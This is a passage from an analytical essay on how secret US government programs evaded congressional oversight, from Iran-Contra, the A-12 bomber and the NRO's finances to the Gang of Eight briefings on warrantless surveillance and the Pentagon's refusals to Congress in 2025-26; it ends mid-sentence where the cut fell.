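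The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, says that Bush and members of the cabinet also failed to hand over notes and diaries that investigators had specifically requested. Walsh's staff needed more than five years to get several of them to acknowledge that much of this material existed. Walsh concluded that Reagan had gone along with a cover-up. But a prosecutor on the case reported finding no evidence that Reagan or Bush had hidden information from investigators, according to ABC13's *Reagan, Bush not criminally liable in Iran-Contra affair*.

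### Were these only mistakes of judgment?

Cheney and colleagues called the falsification of records in November 1986 deplorable, but they saw the affair as a set of "mistakes in judgment" by people without corrupt motives who were worried about the hostages and about communism in Central America. They put much of the blame on Congress, which in their view had used vague and constantly changing laws to impose its own foreign policy. They thought the excessive secrecy of the Iran initiative grew out of a legitimate fear of leaks from both the executive branch and Congress. They believed the administration had the better legal argument on the Boland Amendment, but thought an open confrontation with Congress would have been healthier than working around the law in secret.

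Some of this is persuasive. Between 1982 and 1986 Congress banned aid to the contras for one purpose, capped the aid, ended military support, paid for food and medicine, allowed intelligence sharing and then approved $100 million. An official could honestly have been unsure what was legal in a given month. A leak about the Iranian talks could also have endangered the hostages, which gave the president a reason to keep the circle small for a time.

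The fear of leaks explains the contra secrecy much less well. The majority in the U.S. Congress report replied that the governments of Nicaragua and its neighbors knew about the operation, as did the countries that North's colleagues had asked for money and weapons, and the press in Moscow and Havana. North testified to much of this. Members of Congress wanted to know whether the U.S. government was arming the contras, which the Sandinistas already knew, and had not asked for flight paths or pilots' names.

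Poindexter's testimony is the strongest evidence against the defense that secrecy was meant to prevent leaks. He said that if members of Congress had found out what the staff was doing, they would very likely have tightened the law, and "I didn't want that to happen." Even a legislator who would never leak could have voted to tighten the law, so Poindexter had just as much reason to keep that legislator from finding out. Uncertainty about the law is not much of a defense either. If North and Poindexter were confident that the amendment did not cover them, they could have argued that to Hamilton in 1985. Instead, they assured him and his colleagues that the activity was not taking place.

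## What have special access and unacknowledged military programs kept from Congress?

North and Poindexter had to improvise their secrecy, but officials in approved military programs rarely did, because the access rules already kept most overseers out. Members of Congress funded the atomic bomb without knowing what it was, and fifty years later the price of an office complex in the Washington suburbs surprised senators. Sometimes officials withheld the facts on purpose. In other cases the figures had reached the Pentagon or even Congress, but the people who would have understood them could not see them or did not notice them.

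### Paying for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, needed more money than the War Department could easily hide. By February 1945 it employed about 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) told his superior, Henry Stimson, in the memorandum *Manhattan district* that the department took the money from general appropriations for the Army Corps of Engineers and from a fund called "Expediting Production". Officials told a House appropriations subcommittee in closed sessions that the requests for these funds were so large because of a secret project.

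The subcommittee therefore knew that the project existed and was expensive, but not what it was for. Only eight legislators understood an $800 million appropriation in 1944, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said after the war that the leaders of both chambers were among those who knew its importance. They told other members that the spending was part of the war effort and could not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

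Some members asked questions anyway. Senator Harry Truman's committee investigating war spending decided to visit the project's site at Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The public learned of the bomb in August, when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

Representative Albert Engel, a member of the House subcommittee, had heard stories of waste and wanted to inspect the project in early 1944. Patterson talked him out of it. A year later Engel was angry that the department still refused him any details, so Patterson and Groves met him and two colleagues. Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson said he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that highly qualified scientists and capable companies stood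 behind it. Much of the conversation was about land, housing and roads. The two colleagues suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of those costs, and Patterson recommended this to Stimson because he thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

That breakdown would have helped Engel investigate the stories of waste without revealing anything about the weapon. The department could have offered it a year earlier, but considered it only when Engel was angry and a House debate on the money was days away. The project was also less secure than its treatment of Congress might suggest. Aftergood (2014), a specialist in government secrecy, noted that it generated more than 1,500 leak investigations. He also called it the template for the secret programs of the Cold War, which inherited its hidden budgets and its minimal notice to Congress.

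### The Army's secret units and Yellow Fruit

After the American military failed to rescue hostages from Tehran in April 1980, the Army built up secret units for special operations and spying. According to Time, the Pentagon briefed key members of Congress, who agreed to provide $90 million, but did not tell them that $20 million would pay for a new spy unit called the Intelligence Support Activity. The unit grew from about 50 people to 283 by 1985.

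Congressional investigators were furious when they found out about the unit. They had been looking into a retired officer's plan for a private raid into Laos, which the unit had supported with cameras and plane tickets. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger ordered the unit disbanded in early 1982. It kept operating while Army commanders negotiated with his office, and in 1983 the National Security Council let it continue under strict controls.

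Yellow Fruit was a smaller unit, formed in 1982 to make sure the other special operations units kept their secrets. It used a company in Annandale, Virginia, called Business Security International, as cover. In 1983 two of its members accused their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Dale Duncan, of covering nearly $90,000 in missing money with false receipts. A colonel who had overseen the secret units looked into the complaint and at first concluded that the accusers could not prove it. The colonel's rival, the head of the Intelligence Support Activity, then sent the accusers to more senior officers. The Army disbanded Yellow Fruit in December 1983, and an Army court convicted Duncan in 1986.

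Investigators found that Duncan's expenses were a small part of a much larger problem. The secret units had improperly drawn $170 million from outside accounts to pad their budgets, and after four years the Army still could not trace $11.5 million of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$11.5 Million in Army Spy Funds Missing*. The units had routinely shredded their accounting records, so auditors had to work from bank documents and informal receipts. General John Vessey, then the Army's second-ranking officer, had approved the shredding in 1982. He said he had not known it broke Pentagon and White House rules, Stars and Stripes (1988) reported. The affair led to sanctions against more than 500 people.

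The Army tried to recover only about $150,000 from seven people. Without records, nobody can tell whether the rest of the $11.5 million was stolen or spent honestly. In a related case in 1985, an Army judge acquitted a sergeant accused of misspending covert funds. The judge said the Army had chosen its methods "to circumvent accountability for money", according to Gerth (1987), in *Pentagon Linking Secret Army Unit to Contra Money*.

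The missing records also made it hard to check a more serious allegation. In April 1987 the Pentagon said that Yellow Fruit had set up a Swiss bank account, and that North and Secord might later have used it to arm the contras. CBS News had reported a withdrawal of $2.5 million from the account in a single day in 1985. Gerth reported that the Pentagon had no records of the account and had not known about it before the broadcast. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times' *Story of a Pentagon Secret Swiss Account Unverified* (1987) cited a source familiar with the inquiry who said there was no evidence the account existed. The link between Yellow Fruit and the Iran-Contra money is best treated as unproven.

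### The A-12 and the analyst without access

Congress passed the main reporting law for special access programs in December 1987. A month later the Navy signed a contract for one of the largest such programs, the A-12 stealth bomber, which was designed to fly from aircraft carriers. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop it for a target price of $4.38 billion. The government and the companies would share costs above the target until the total reached $4.78 billion, and the companies would pay everything beyond that.

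Congress knew about the aircraft, then called the Advanced Tactical Aircraft, and had required the Pentagon to submit cost reports on it and two other secret weapons (Congressional Research Service, 1989). But Congress had no independent check on the Navy's estimates.

A Pentagon office under Gary Christle normally provided such a check. It compared contractors' cost reports with the record of earlier programs, and often spotted trouble before the military services admitted it. Wayne Abba, who worked there, recalled in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that classification kept the office away from the A-12. Yet the Navy sent the A-12's cost reports to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in the Pentagon every quarter, and staff stored them there under special access procedures, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

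Christle's office got access on March 26, 1990, during Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney's review of major aircraft. Within about two days Christle concluded that the contract would run at least $1 billion over its ceiling.

| When | Who made the estimate | Cost of the development contract |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | About $200 million over the ceiling |
| Second half of 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million over, and a year late |
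| March 1990 | Christle | At least $1 billion over |
| April 13, 1990 | The head of General Dynamics | At most $100 to $300 million over |
| April 26, 1990 | Cheney, to Congress | Within the ceiling |
| December 1990 | The Navy's program office | $7.5 billion, or about $2.7 billion over |

John Betti, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, heard Christle's figure on April 4. He considered Christle "very knowledgeable" but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and he relied on assurances from the Navy and the companies instead. Christle was new to the program because the access rules had kept him out since it began in 1984. The rules therefore delayed his warning and also gave Betti a reason to discount it.

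Cheney heard the estimate in a briefing on April 5, but it received little emphasis. Three weeks later he told Congress that development would stay within the ceiling and that the aircraft would fly by early 1991, according to *Navy's A-12 Avenger*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors admitted that they would miss the schedule and could not absorb the overrun or meet some of the specifications.

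The Navy terminated the contract on January 7, 1991, after the government had spent almost $2.7 billion on it, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991). Auditors had found $227 million in overpayments, which the Navy said it had recovered. Betti had already resigned. The contractors sued, and the two sides did not settle until 2014.

Secrecy seems to explain only part of this. The Navy's inquiry concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had used them properly, and the Department of Defense Inspector General accepted its account. Several officials who did have access had foreseen the trouble. The comptroller's staff put their estimate in a draft budget decision in 1989, but the Pentagon withdrew it after Betti and the Navy secretary objected. Abba wrote that an admiral suppressed bad cost figures to avoid distracting a senior Navy official from approving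 the next stage. The inspector general found no deliberate suppression of Christle's estimate within Cheney's office.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy among several causes, including overoptimistic contractors and officials reluctant to challenge their superiors. That seems fair, since earlier access would have given Christle time to establish himself on the program before Cheney testified, but Betti had already dismissed a similar warning from people who were not new to it.

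The inspector general also found that security rules had let a contractor take control of its overseers' notes. In January 1990, Pentagon cost analysts visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth. When they left, they had to hand over any notes they had taken inside the secure area for a classification review. One set went missing, and the contractor decided it had contained nothing classified. The inspector general thought the procedure probably complied with the regulations, but questioned any procedure that let a contractor take charge of its overseers' work. She recommended that Cheney address oversight of special access programs in general.

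### The spy satellite agency's building and its savings

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates American spy satellites. The government created it around 1960 and did not admit its existence until 1992. On August 8, 1994, after President Bill Clinton declassified the project, senators revealed that the agency had nearly finished a four-tower, million-square-foot headquarters in Virginia. The Los Angeles Times' *Huge Spy Office Sneaks Up on Senators* (1994) put the cost at $310 million and reported that the agency's overseers in Congress had not known about the building. The Virginian-Pilot reported that the only sign outside the main gate named a contractor, Rockwell.

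Dennis DeConcini, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate that the committee's auditors had found a budget of $347 million for the NRO's headquarters, according to the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994). Senior members of the committee said that the true cost was "never effectively disclosed", according to Deseret News' *Cost of Spy Complex Shocks Senators*. But Martin Faga, who had headed the NRO until 1993, told Washington Technology (1994) that Congress had approved the headquarters in 1990 and that it was under budget. Dan Glickman, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, defended the agencies against the charge of deceiving Congress, though he allowed that members might disagree with some of the NRO's procedures (Congressional Record, 1994).

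Both sides had a point. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on NRO Headquarters Project* (1994) reprints the NRO's budget submissions on the building since the project began, so the agency had not kept it entirely out of its paperwork. Most likely those documents mentioned the building in a way that did not make its full price obvious to a busy reader. Congress's remedy fits this explanation, since it required intelligence agencies to clearly identify every construction project costing more than $750,000, according to the Congressional Record (1994). Officials who sent the submissions could honestly say they had informed Congress, even if the senators who received them did not know the full price.

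A year later Congress learned that the NRO had also accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent money without telling its congressional overseers or its supervisors at the Pentagon and the CIA, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. An agency that builds satellites over several years may receive funds well before the bills arrive, and the NRO had carried the unspent money forward from year to year. Later estimates were higher. Aviation Week's *Depletion of NRO's budget may have gone too far, Kaminski says* put the total at $3.8 billion, and a new financial manager at the agency put it at $4 billion, according to the Congressional Record of a House debate in May 1996.

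The first sign of trouble was in the NRO's finances, which the House and the Senate complained about in June 1995. CIA Director John Deutch then began an inquiry. That September, *Specter (and Others) Amendment No. 2882* (1995), published in the Congressional Record, proposed to let the NRO carry over no more funds than it needed for one month, and to have the inspectors general of the CIA and the Pentagon review its finances together. Lewthwaite's *Congress Investigates Secrets Of National Spy Satellite Office* reports that the NRO's director and deputy director lost their jobs in February 1996.

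Unlike the Army's $11.5 million, this money was still there. The harm was that Congress had kept appropriating money for an agency that already had billions in reserve, and could not weigh that money against other needs. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, later said that the budget cuts made in response might have gone too far. Supervisors who had known the size of the reserve from the start could have reduced it gradually.

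### What the 1997 commission found

Faga and Deutch both later served on the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, known as the Moynihan commission. It found that the Pentagon had improved its supervision of special access programs. In 1994 the department set up a senior committee to approve new programs and review existing ones every year. According to *Rethinking Classification*, these reviews examined cost, schedule and performance carefully, but did not always look at the security measures or what they cost. Some people also worried that the committee's members were too senior to know enough about those details.

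Contractors told the commission that many special access programs seemed to have unlimited security budgets. One company's security officer brought a thick set of forms that different program managers had written, often to collect the same information. The commission recommended a single set of security standards within a year. It also noted that some programs had been created but not yet formally approved, so its count of about 150 approved Pentagon programs understated the total under way.

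*Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997) compares secrecy to government regulation. Congress had required agencies to publish ordinary regulations since the 1930s, so citizens could read them and object, but people affected by secrecy cannot know how far it extends. In 1995, officials made almost 400,000 new Top Secret designations.

For the same reason, nobody can calculate from the known cases how often programs deceive Congress. Auditors, insiders or suspicious committees exposed the troubles of the Army units, the A-12 and the NRO. A program that successfully concealed its problems would have left no hearing or audit. Programs that reported properly are also easy to miss because they seldom cause a scandal. Time found that even the Army's secret units had properly described most of their clandestine activities to the oversight committees.

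### The claim about unidentified craft

A claim that a program remains hidden is even harder to settle. In July 2023 David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, testified to a House subcommittee that the government had for decades run a secret program to recover crashed craft of nonhuman origin and copy their technology. He said the program had escaped congressional oversight, and that officials had denied him access to it while he was working with a Pentagon task force on unidentified craft. Grusch had not seen such a craft himself and based his account on interviews with more than 40 people.

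Congress had already ordered a historical review from the Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, which investigates reports of unidentified craft. In findings published in March 2024, the office reported no evidence that the government or its contractors had ever possessed extraterrestrial technology. Some of the programs that witnesses had described were real and secret but unrelated to alien craft, and the office concluded that they had been properly reported to Congress. Another supposed program, Kona Blue, was a proposal that the Department of Homeland Security had rejected. A piece of metal supposedly from a crashed craft was an ordinary manufactured alloy. The office attributed much of the story to a small group of believers who had repeated it to one another and to officials.

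In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported another possible source of the story. For decades, some Air Force officers joining secret programs had been hazed with a fake briefing about a project to copy alien craft, and many never learned that it was false. Such an officer could testify sincerely but wrongly, as Motley did in 1985 when he told senators that nobody was soliciting money for the contras. The Pentagon had left the hazing out of its 2024 report, which gave doubters a reason to ask what else was missing.

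An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence against a program's existence when the search was more likely to find a real one. Suppose *p* is the probability, before the search, that the program exists, and *d* is the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). To take invented numbers, a starting probability of 10 percent falls to about 1 percent if *d* is 90 percent, but only to about 8 percent if *d* is 20 percent. Much of the disagreement about the 2024 review is about *d*. The office said that it had full access to the programs it needed to see. Skeptics reply that the people running an unacknowledged program would have kept it off any list they gave the office.

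That reply would work equally well against any search, so it isn't evidence that the program exists. It is better to look for things a program cannot do without, such as money, staff and buildings. The Army units' missing money and the NRO's reserve came to light within a few years, partly through financial records. A program that had lasted for decades and involved several companies would have needed far more of these resources. The Greenbrier bunker showed that long secrecy is possible, but it was a single site and was eventually exposed. Grusch's central claim is therefore very unlikely. It is much more plausible that some ordinary weapons program was reported to Congress late or under a vague heading, and the 2024 review could not rule that out for programs that no witness had mentioned.

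Requests for records do not settle the question either. In May 2025 the Department of Defense Inspector General received a request for records about people who had reported programs on unidentified craft. The reply included a notice that Congress had excluded certain law enforcement and national security records from the Freedom of Information Act, and that receiving the notice did not indicate whether any such records existed. The office sends this notice to every requester, whether or not there is a program to hide.

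## What happens when only a few members of Congress are told?

The committees that investigated Iran-Contra wanted some legislators to hear about every covert action early enough to object. Congress enacted much of what the committees proposed. After September 11, 2001, the White House told four legislators about a new surveillance program within weeks of starting it. But the four legislators could not get legal advice on the program or discuss it with their colleagues, and it ran for four years before the rest of Congress could debate it.

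### What Congress changed after Iran-Contra

The U.S. Congress report of 1987 ended with more than 20 recommendations. Many concerned the president's findings on covert action.

| Recommendation in 1987 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Written findings, signed before the operation or, in an emergency, within 48 hours | Law since 1991, with a ban on retroactive findings |
| No finding can authorize breaking a statute | Law since 1991 |
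| Findings name the agencies taking part, and Congress learns the identity of any third party | Partly law since 1991: a finding must say whether a third party will take part, but not who it is |
| An independent CIA inspector general, confirmed by the Senate | Law since 1989 |
| Senate confirmation of the CIA's general counsel | Law since 1996 |
| Notice to Congress no later than 48 hours after a finding | Not law; the deadline is still "in a timely fashion" |
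| Asking a foreign country or private citizen to carry out a covert action counts as one | Not law; President George H. W. Bush vetoed a 1990 bill partly over a similar clause |
| Findings lapse after a year unless the president renews them | Not law |

The new rules on findings address particular abuses. Reagan's retroactive finding of December 1985 would now have no legal effect, and a finding would have to mention Saudi Arabia's money. But the rules only help if somebody writes a finding, and North's contra operation never had one. An official willing to run an operation without a finding has little reason to care what one must contain.

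Bush also resisted a fixed deadline for telling Congress. He wrote to the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee that when he gave no advance notice, he expected to give notice within a few days, but he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the legislators negotiating the 1991 law answered that "timely" meant within a few days, but admitted that they could not stop a president from claiming otherwise. Robert Gates, Bush's nominee to run the CIA, said he would contemplate resigning if a president withheld notice longer than that.

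### One lawyer for the surveillance program

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. Under a 1978 law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it generally needed an order from a special court to conduct such surveillance inside the United States. In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications without a court order if it had reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. He renewed the authorization about every 45 days. The New York Times revealed the interceptions in December 2005, but the government kept other activities authorized by the same document secret for longer.

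Congress later ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the program. They interviewed about 200 people for their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), though several central figures declined or did not reply. According to Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, Bush personally decided which people without an operational role could know about the program.

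The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, gathered 80 to 90 people in a conference room to explain what the president had authorized. John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the legal opinions supporting the program. The office advises the executive branch on what is lawful, and Yoo was the only lawyer there who knew of the program until he left in May 2003. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned about this work from the press. The office's lawyers normally checked one another's opinions, but nobody else there could check these.

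Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorization on the day he learned of the program. Hayden took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the program was lawful. Gonzales told the inspectors general that the signature would also have political value if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the program.

Yoo had argued that Congress never clearly meant the 1978 law to restrict the president in wartime. But his opinion did not mention the law's section on wartime, which allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. It also left out the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown*, a leading case on how far a president can act against the will of Congress, and described some of the program's activities inaccurately. A second lawyer in the office would very probably have noticed at least the two omissions.

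The restrictions also affected the people who wrote the case for renewing the program. CIA analysts prepared an assessment of the terrorist threat for each renewal, but at first they didn't know what it was for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph recommending that the president authorize the surveillance. A senior White House official had originally supplied that paragraph. If the threat information seemed weak, a CIA lawyer could ask the analysts for more. People who worked on later versions called the documents the "scary memos". Because the early analysts didn't know the purpose of their assessments, they could describe a real threat honestly but had no chance to say whether it justified the program.

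Some of the checks inside the program worked. The NSA's inspector general tested samples of the files on surveillance targets and found no intentional misuse. These tests covered whether staff followed the president's authorization, but not whether he had the power to give it. Of the surveillance court's judges, only the presiding judge had access to the program before 2006. Prosecutors have to give defendants certain evidence, but no terrorism prosecutor had access until mid-2004. The Justice Department's inspector general recommended that the department consider whether it had to re-examine old cases.

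Two new lawyers changed the program more than any legislator did. Patrick Philbin took over Yoo's role in 2003 and persuaded the vice president's counsel to give Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the office, access to the program. By December they were telling the White House that the program might not be able to continue in its current form. In March 2004, while Ashcroft was in the hospital, the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to support renewal without changes. The White House renewed the program without the Justice Department, then agreed to modify it after several senior officials considered resigning.

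### What the briefed members could do

The first congressional briefing, on October 25, 2001, was for the chair and the senior opposition member of each intelligence committee. The NSA counted 17 briefings for members and staff before the newspaper story in December 2005, and about 32 in the 13 months after it. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody at the briefings had ever suggested stopping the program.

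At least one member had put his doubts in writing. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter after a briefing on July 17, 2003. In a passage that Media Matters (2006) reprinted, Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel on his own. He felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities", according to OODA Loop's *Democrats Say They Never OK’d Wiretapping*. He released the letter in December 2005, while Bush was publicly defending the program, UPI (2005) reported. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said the letter "puzzled" him and disputed that Rockefeller had held such deep concerns, according to The Washington Times (2005).

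Even if Rockefeller had been certain the program was illegal, he would have had few ways to stop it. Congress has no veto over a covert action. It can refuse money, but the CIA usually pays the first costs of a covert action from a reserve fund that Congress fills once a year. To cut off a program, the briefed members would have to persuade their committees not to refill the reserve, which they could hardly do without explaining why. The same difficulty applies to any bill or hearing, because a legislator's power comes mostly from persuading other legislators, and members who receive a restricted briefing may not discuss the program with their colleagues.

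Congress is partly to blame for the limits on these briefings. The sponsors of the Gang of Eight procedure, which Congress created in 1980, expected the eight leaders to decide when to inform the full intelligence committees, and expected the committees to write rules for this. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the committees had written them. Members who took part said the restrictions in use had come from the executive branch. Representative Jane Harman, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained to President Bush in 2006 that members could not take notes, seek legal advice or discuss what they heard with colleagues on the committee.

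A member who stays silent in a secret briefing can later appear to have consented. On March 10, 2004, during the dispute with the Justice Department, Cheney called the Gang of Eight to an emergency meeting at the White House. Nobody invited the Justice Department, so the leaders did not hear its legal objections firsthand. Gonzales later testified that the leaders had agreed the program should continue. Three Democrats who attended, Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, denied that they had agreed. The inspectors general had Gonzales's handwritten notes but did not try to interview the legislators, so their report could not settle who was right.

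### The CIA's secret prisons

From 2002 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and interrogated some of them with methods that included waterboarding, which simulates drowning. The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed more than six million pages of records and published a summary of its findings in December 2014. It found that the CIA first described the methods to the committee's leaders in September 2002, a month after it had begun waterboarding a prisoner. The other members did not hear about them until September 6, 2006, the day President Bush told the public about the program.

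Senior members of the executive branch were also briefed late. Secretary of State Colin Powell and Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld received no detailed briefing until September 2003, according to the Senate study. According to a CIA message from that summer, the White House worried that Powell would be furious if he knew. The study found no CIA record of anyone at the agency briefing Bush on the specific methods before April 2006, but Bush wrote in his memoir that he had approved them in 2002.

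The CIA cited that memoir in its June 2013 reply. It denied having set out to mislead Congress and said the White House had decided to tell so few legislators about the program. Republicans on the committee objected that the study's staff had not interviewed any of the officials involved. This weakens the study's conclusions about motives, which officials rarely write down, but it matters much less for the dates of the briefings.

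The program also tested the CIA's independent inspector general, one of the main reforms after Iran-Contra. The agency did not tell him about the interrogations until after a prisoner died in November 2002. He finished a highly critical review in May 2004. The reform had produced a serious investigation, but at first only the leaders of the intelligence committees could read the review, so most of the legislators who might have acted on it could not.

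In February 2003 Harman wrote to the CIA advising it not to destroy its interrogation videotapes. The CIA destroyed them in 2005, and the public found out two years later. In 2009 Pelosi, by then Speaker of the House, said that CIA officers had told her in September 2002 that they were not using waterboarding. The CIA's list of past briefings indicated that the officers had described the methods already in use. Neither side could prove its account because there was no agreed record of the meeting.

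It isn't clear that the law allowed such narrow briefings for either program. The Gang of Eight procedure applies only to covert action. Before becoming director of national intelligence in 2009, Dennis Blair told the Senate that neither the surveillance nor the CIA's detention program was covert action or should have been subject to the Gang of Eight limits. Secrecy News pointed out that this appeared to conflict with a statement by Hayden, who had moved from the NSA to run the CIA. Officials could instead cite a more general clause that requires them to keep the committees informed with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, though that clause doesn't mention a group of eight or four members.

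### A program that nobody in Congress knew about

In June 2009 the CIA's new director, Leon Panetta, learned that the agency had kept a counterterrorism program from Congress since 2001. Panetta canceled it and told both intelligence committees the next day. According to news reports, the plan was to send small teams to capture or kill al-Qaeda leaders. The New York Times reported that Vice President Dick Cheney had told the CIA to withhold it from Congress.

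Defenders of the CIA said that the program had never become fully operational, so there had been nothing to report. That argument is weak because the law already required agencies to report significant intelligence activities that they merely anticipated. But the law left officials to judge what was significant, so a plan that kept stopping and starting could go unreported for years. Congress limited this discretion a little in 2010. When deciding whether a step under an existing finding is significant, a president must now consider, among other things, whether it risks lives, costs a lot or needs new authority for research and development.

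Rockefeller had at least been told enough to write to Cheney. Nobody on the committees knew about this program, so they couldn't object to it or ask about it, and they found out only because Panetta decided to tell them.

### The case for telling only a few

Presidents have a reasonable case for restricted briefings. In April 1980, for example, President Jimmy Carter sent a military team to rescue American hostages in Iran. He told the intelligence committees nothing until afterward, because a leak could have killed the rescuers and the hostages. Most members reportedly understood. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress created the Gang of Eight later that year, and telling eight people was an improvement over telling no one.

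Supporters add that the eight can take an objection straight to the president or to their party's leaders, and can try to block funding. Representative Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who had chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said he had complained to Bush at least once and got a policy changed. He called it "nuts" for briefed members to claim that they could do nothing.

Hoekstra's example shows that a private complaint can work when the president is willing to listen. It is less useful when the president has already heard the objection and disagrees, which is when a legislature's other powers matter most. The risk of leaks is also a weaker reason to limit briefings the longer a program runs. A rescue needs secrecy for a few days, but the surveillance program ran for more than five years.

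The legislators who wrote the 1991 law expected presidents to restrict knowledge inside the executive branch just as tightly. Hayden's conference room alone held ten times as many people as the Gang of Eight. Suppose again that each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, which is an invented figure. Adding 30 legislators to 90 people who already know the secret lowers the chance that nobody leaks that year from about 91 percent to about 89 percent. Legislators may well be more likely to leak than intelligence officers, who risk their careers. But Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, was one of the newspaper's sources on the surveillance program, as he later said publicly.

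In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to let the committees, rather than presidents, set the rules for limited briefings. President Barack Obama's advisers said they would recommend a veto. A 2010 compromise kept Gang of Eight briefings but required presidents to give written reasons for using them. Within 180 days, the president must either give every member of the two committees access to the finding or explain in writing why access must stay limited. In the meantime, the other members receive a general description of the finding, so they at least know it exists and can ask about it.

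If the 180-day rule had existed in 2001 and covered the surveillance program, Bush would have had to give the full committees access by late April 2002 or explain to them why not. He could still have denied them access, since the law doesn't limit how long a president can do so if he gives reasons. But dozens of legislators would have known that something was being withheld from them nearly four years before a newspaper reported on the program.

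### Open refusals in 2025 and 2026

Most recent disputes between Congress and the Pentagon don't involve secrecy compartments. In October 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth required Pentagon staff to clear their contacts with Congress through the department's legislative office. Later that month, officials briefed only Republican senators on military strikes against boats suspected of carrying drugs. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, publicly protested.

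The conflict grew after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said after a classified briefing in March that members were "just not getting enough", according to The New Republic's *Even Republicans Flip Out After Classified Pentagon Briefing on Iran* (2026). That month, Hegseth issued a memo ending Pentagon support for congressional trips to the region unless he approved them.

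The memo drew wide attention only in the fall. In October Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said that the Pentagon had refused to let him visit Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. He called it a "cover-up", according to Stassis (2026), *Pentagon barred Qatar base access to hide Iran war damage*. The Atlantic reported in November that Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, had been turned away from a base at around the same time. The Pentagon had also refused to give the Congressional Budget Office information for its September estimate of the war's cost, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Former Pentagon officials say Hegseth blocking senators from visiting Gulf bases*.

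Legislators have toured American forces in wartime since at least 1943, and the visits have been useful, though a military department can have good reasons to keep visitors away from bases during a war. Evelyn Farkas, a former Pentagon official, told Rogelberg that members on one trip during the Iraq war saw that armored vehicles could not withstand roadside bombs. Both parties then pushed to build better ones. Farkas suspected that the Pentagon was now hiding a higher cost for the current war, or using the war as an excuse to ask for more money.

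These refusals may damage oversight as much as a secret program does, but Congress has more ways to respond to them. Murphy knew which base he could not enter and could complain about it in a Facebook video, whereas Rockefeller could not have told the public in 2003 what worried him without revealing a secret program. Lawmakers can also try to restrict funds until they receive a document, but only if they know the document exists. In June 2026, senators added a clause to the annual defense bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over its investigation of a strike on an Iranian elementary school that had killed more than 165 people, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The clause also covered information on the boat strikes (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes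 into Iran school bombing*).

The outcome of an open refusal also depends on politics, because a majority has to care enough to use its powers. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will control the committees and their subpoena power from January. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) urged them to demand answers about the administration's treatment of the intelligence agencies.

A White House order from the same month could make it harder for Congress to know what to ask about. *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that contractors must tell the administration about requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. *Trump's contractor gag order is an affront to Congressional oversight* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that the order would hurt the public as well as the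 companies. The Pentagon already had a similar rule for special access programs. The new order is public, so Congress can fight it as it would any other refusal. But contractors build and run much of what the Pentagon buys, and their employees are among the few people who could tell a committee about a problem it had never heard of.

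## Why do compartments defeat overseers, and does anyone have to intend it?

Iran-Contra, the A-12 bomber and the warrantless surveillance program had little in common as projects, but they escaped their overseers in similar ways. Five features did most of the hiding in these and the other American cases:

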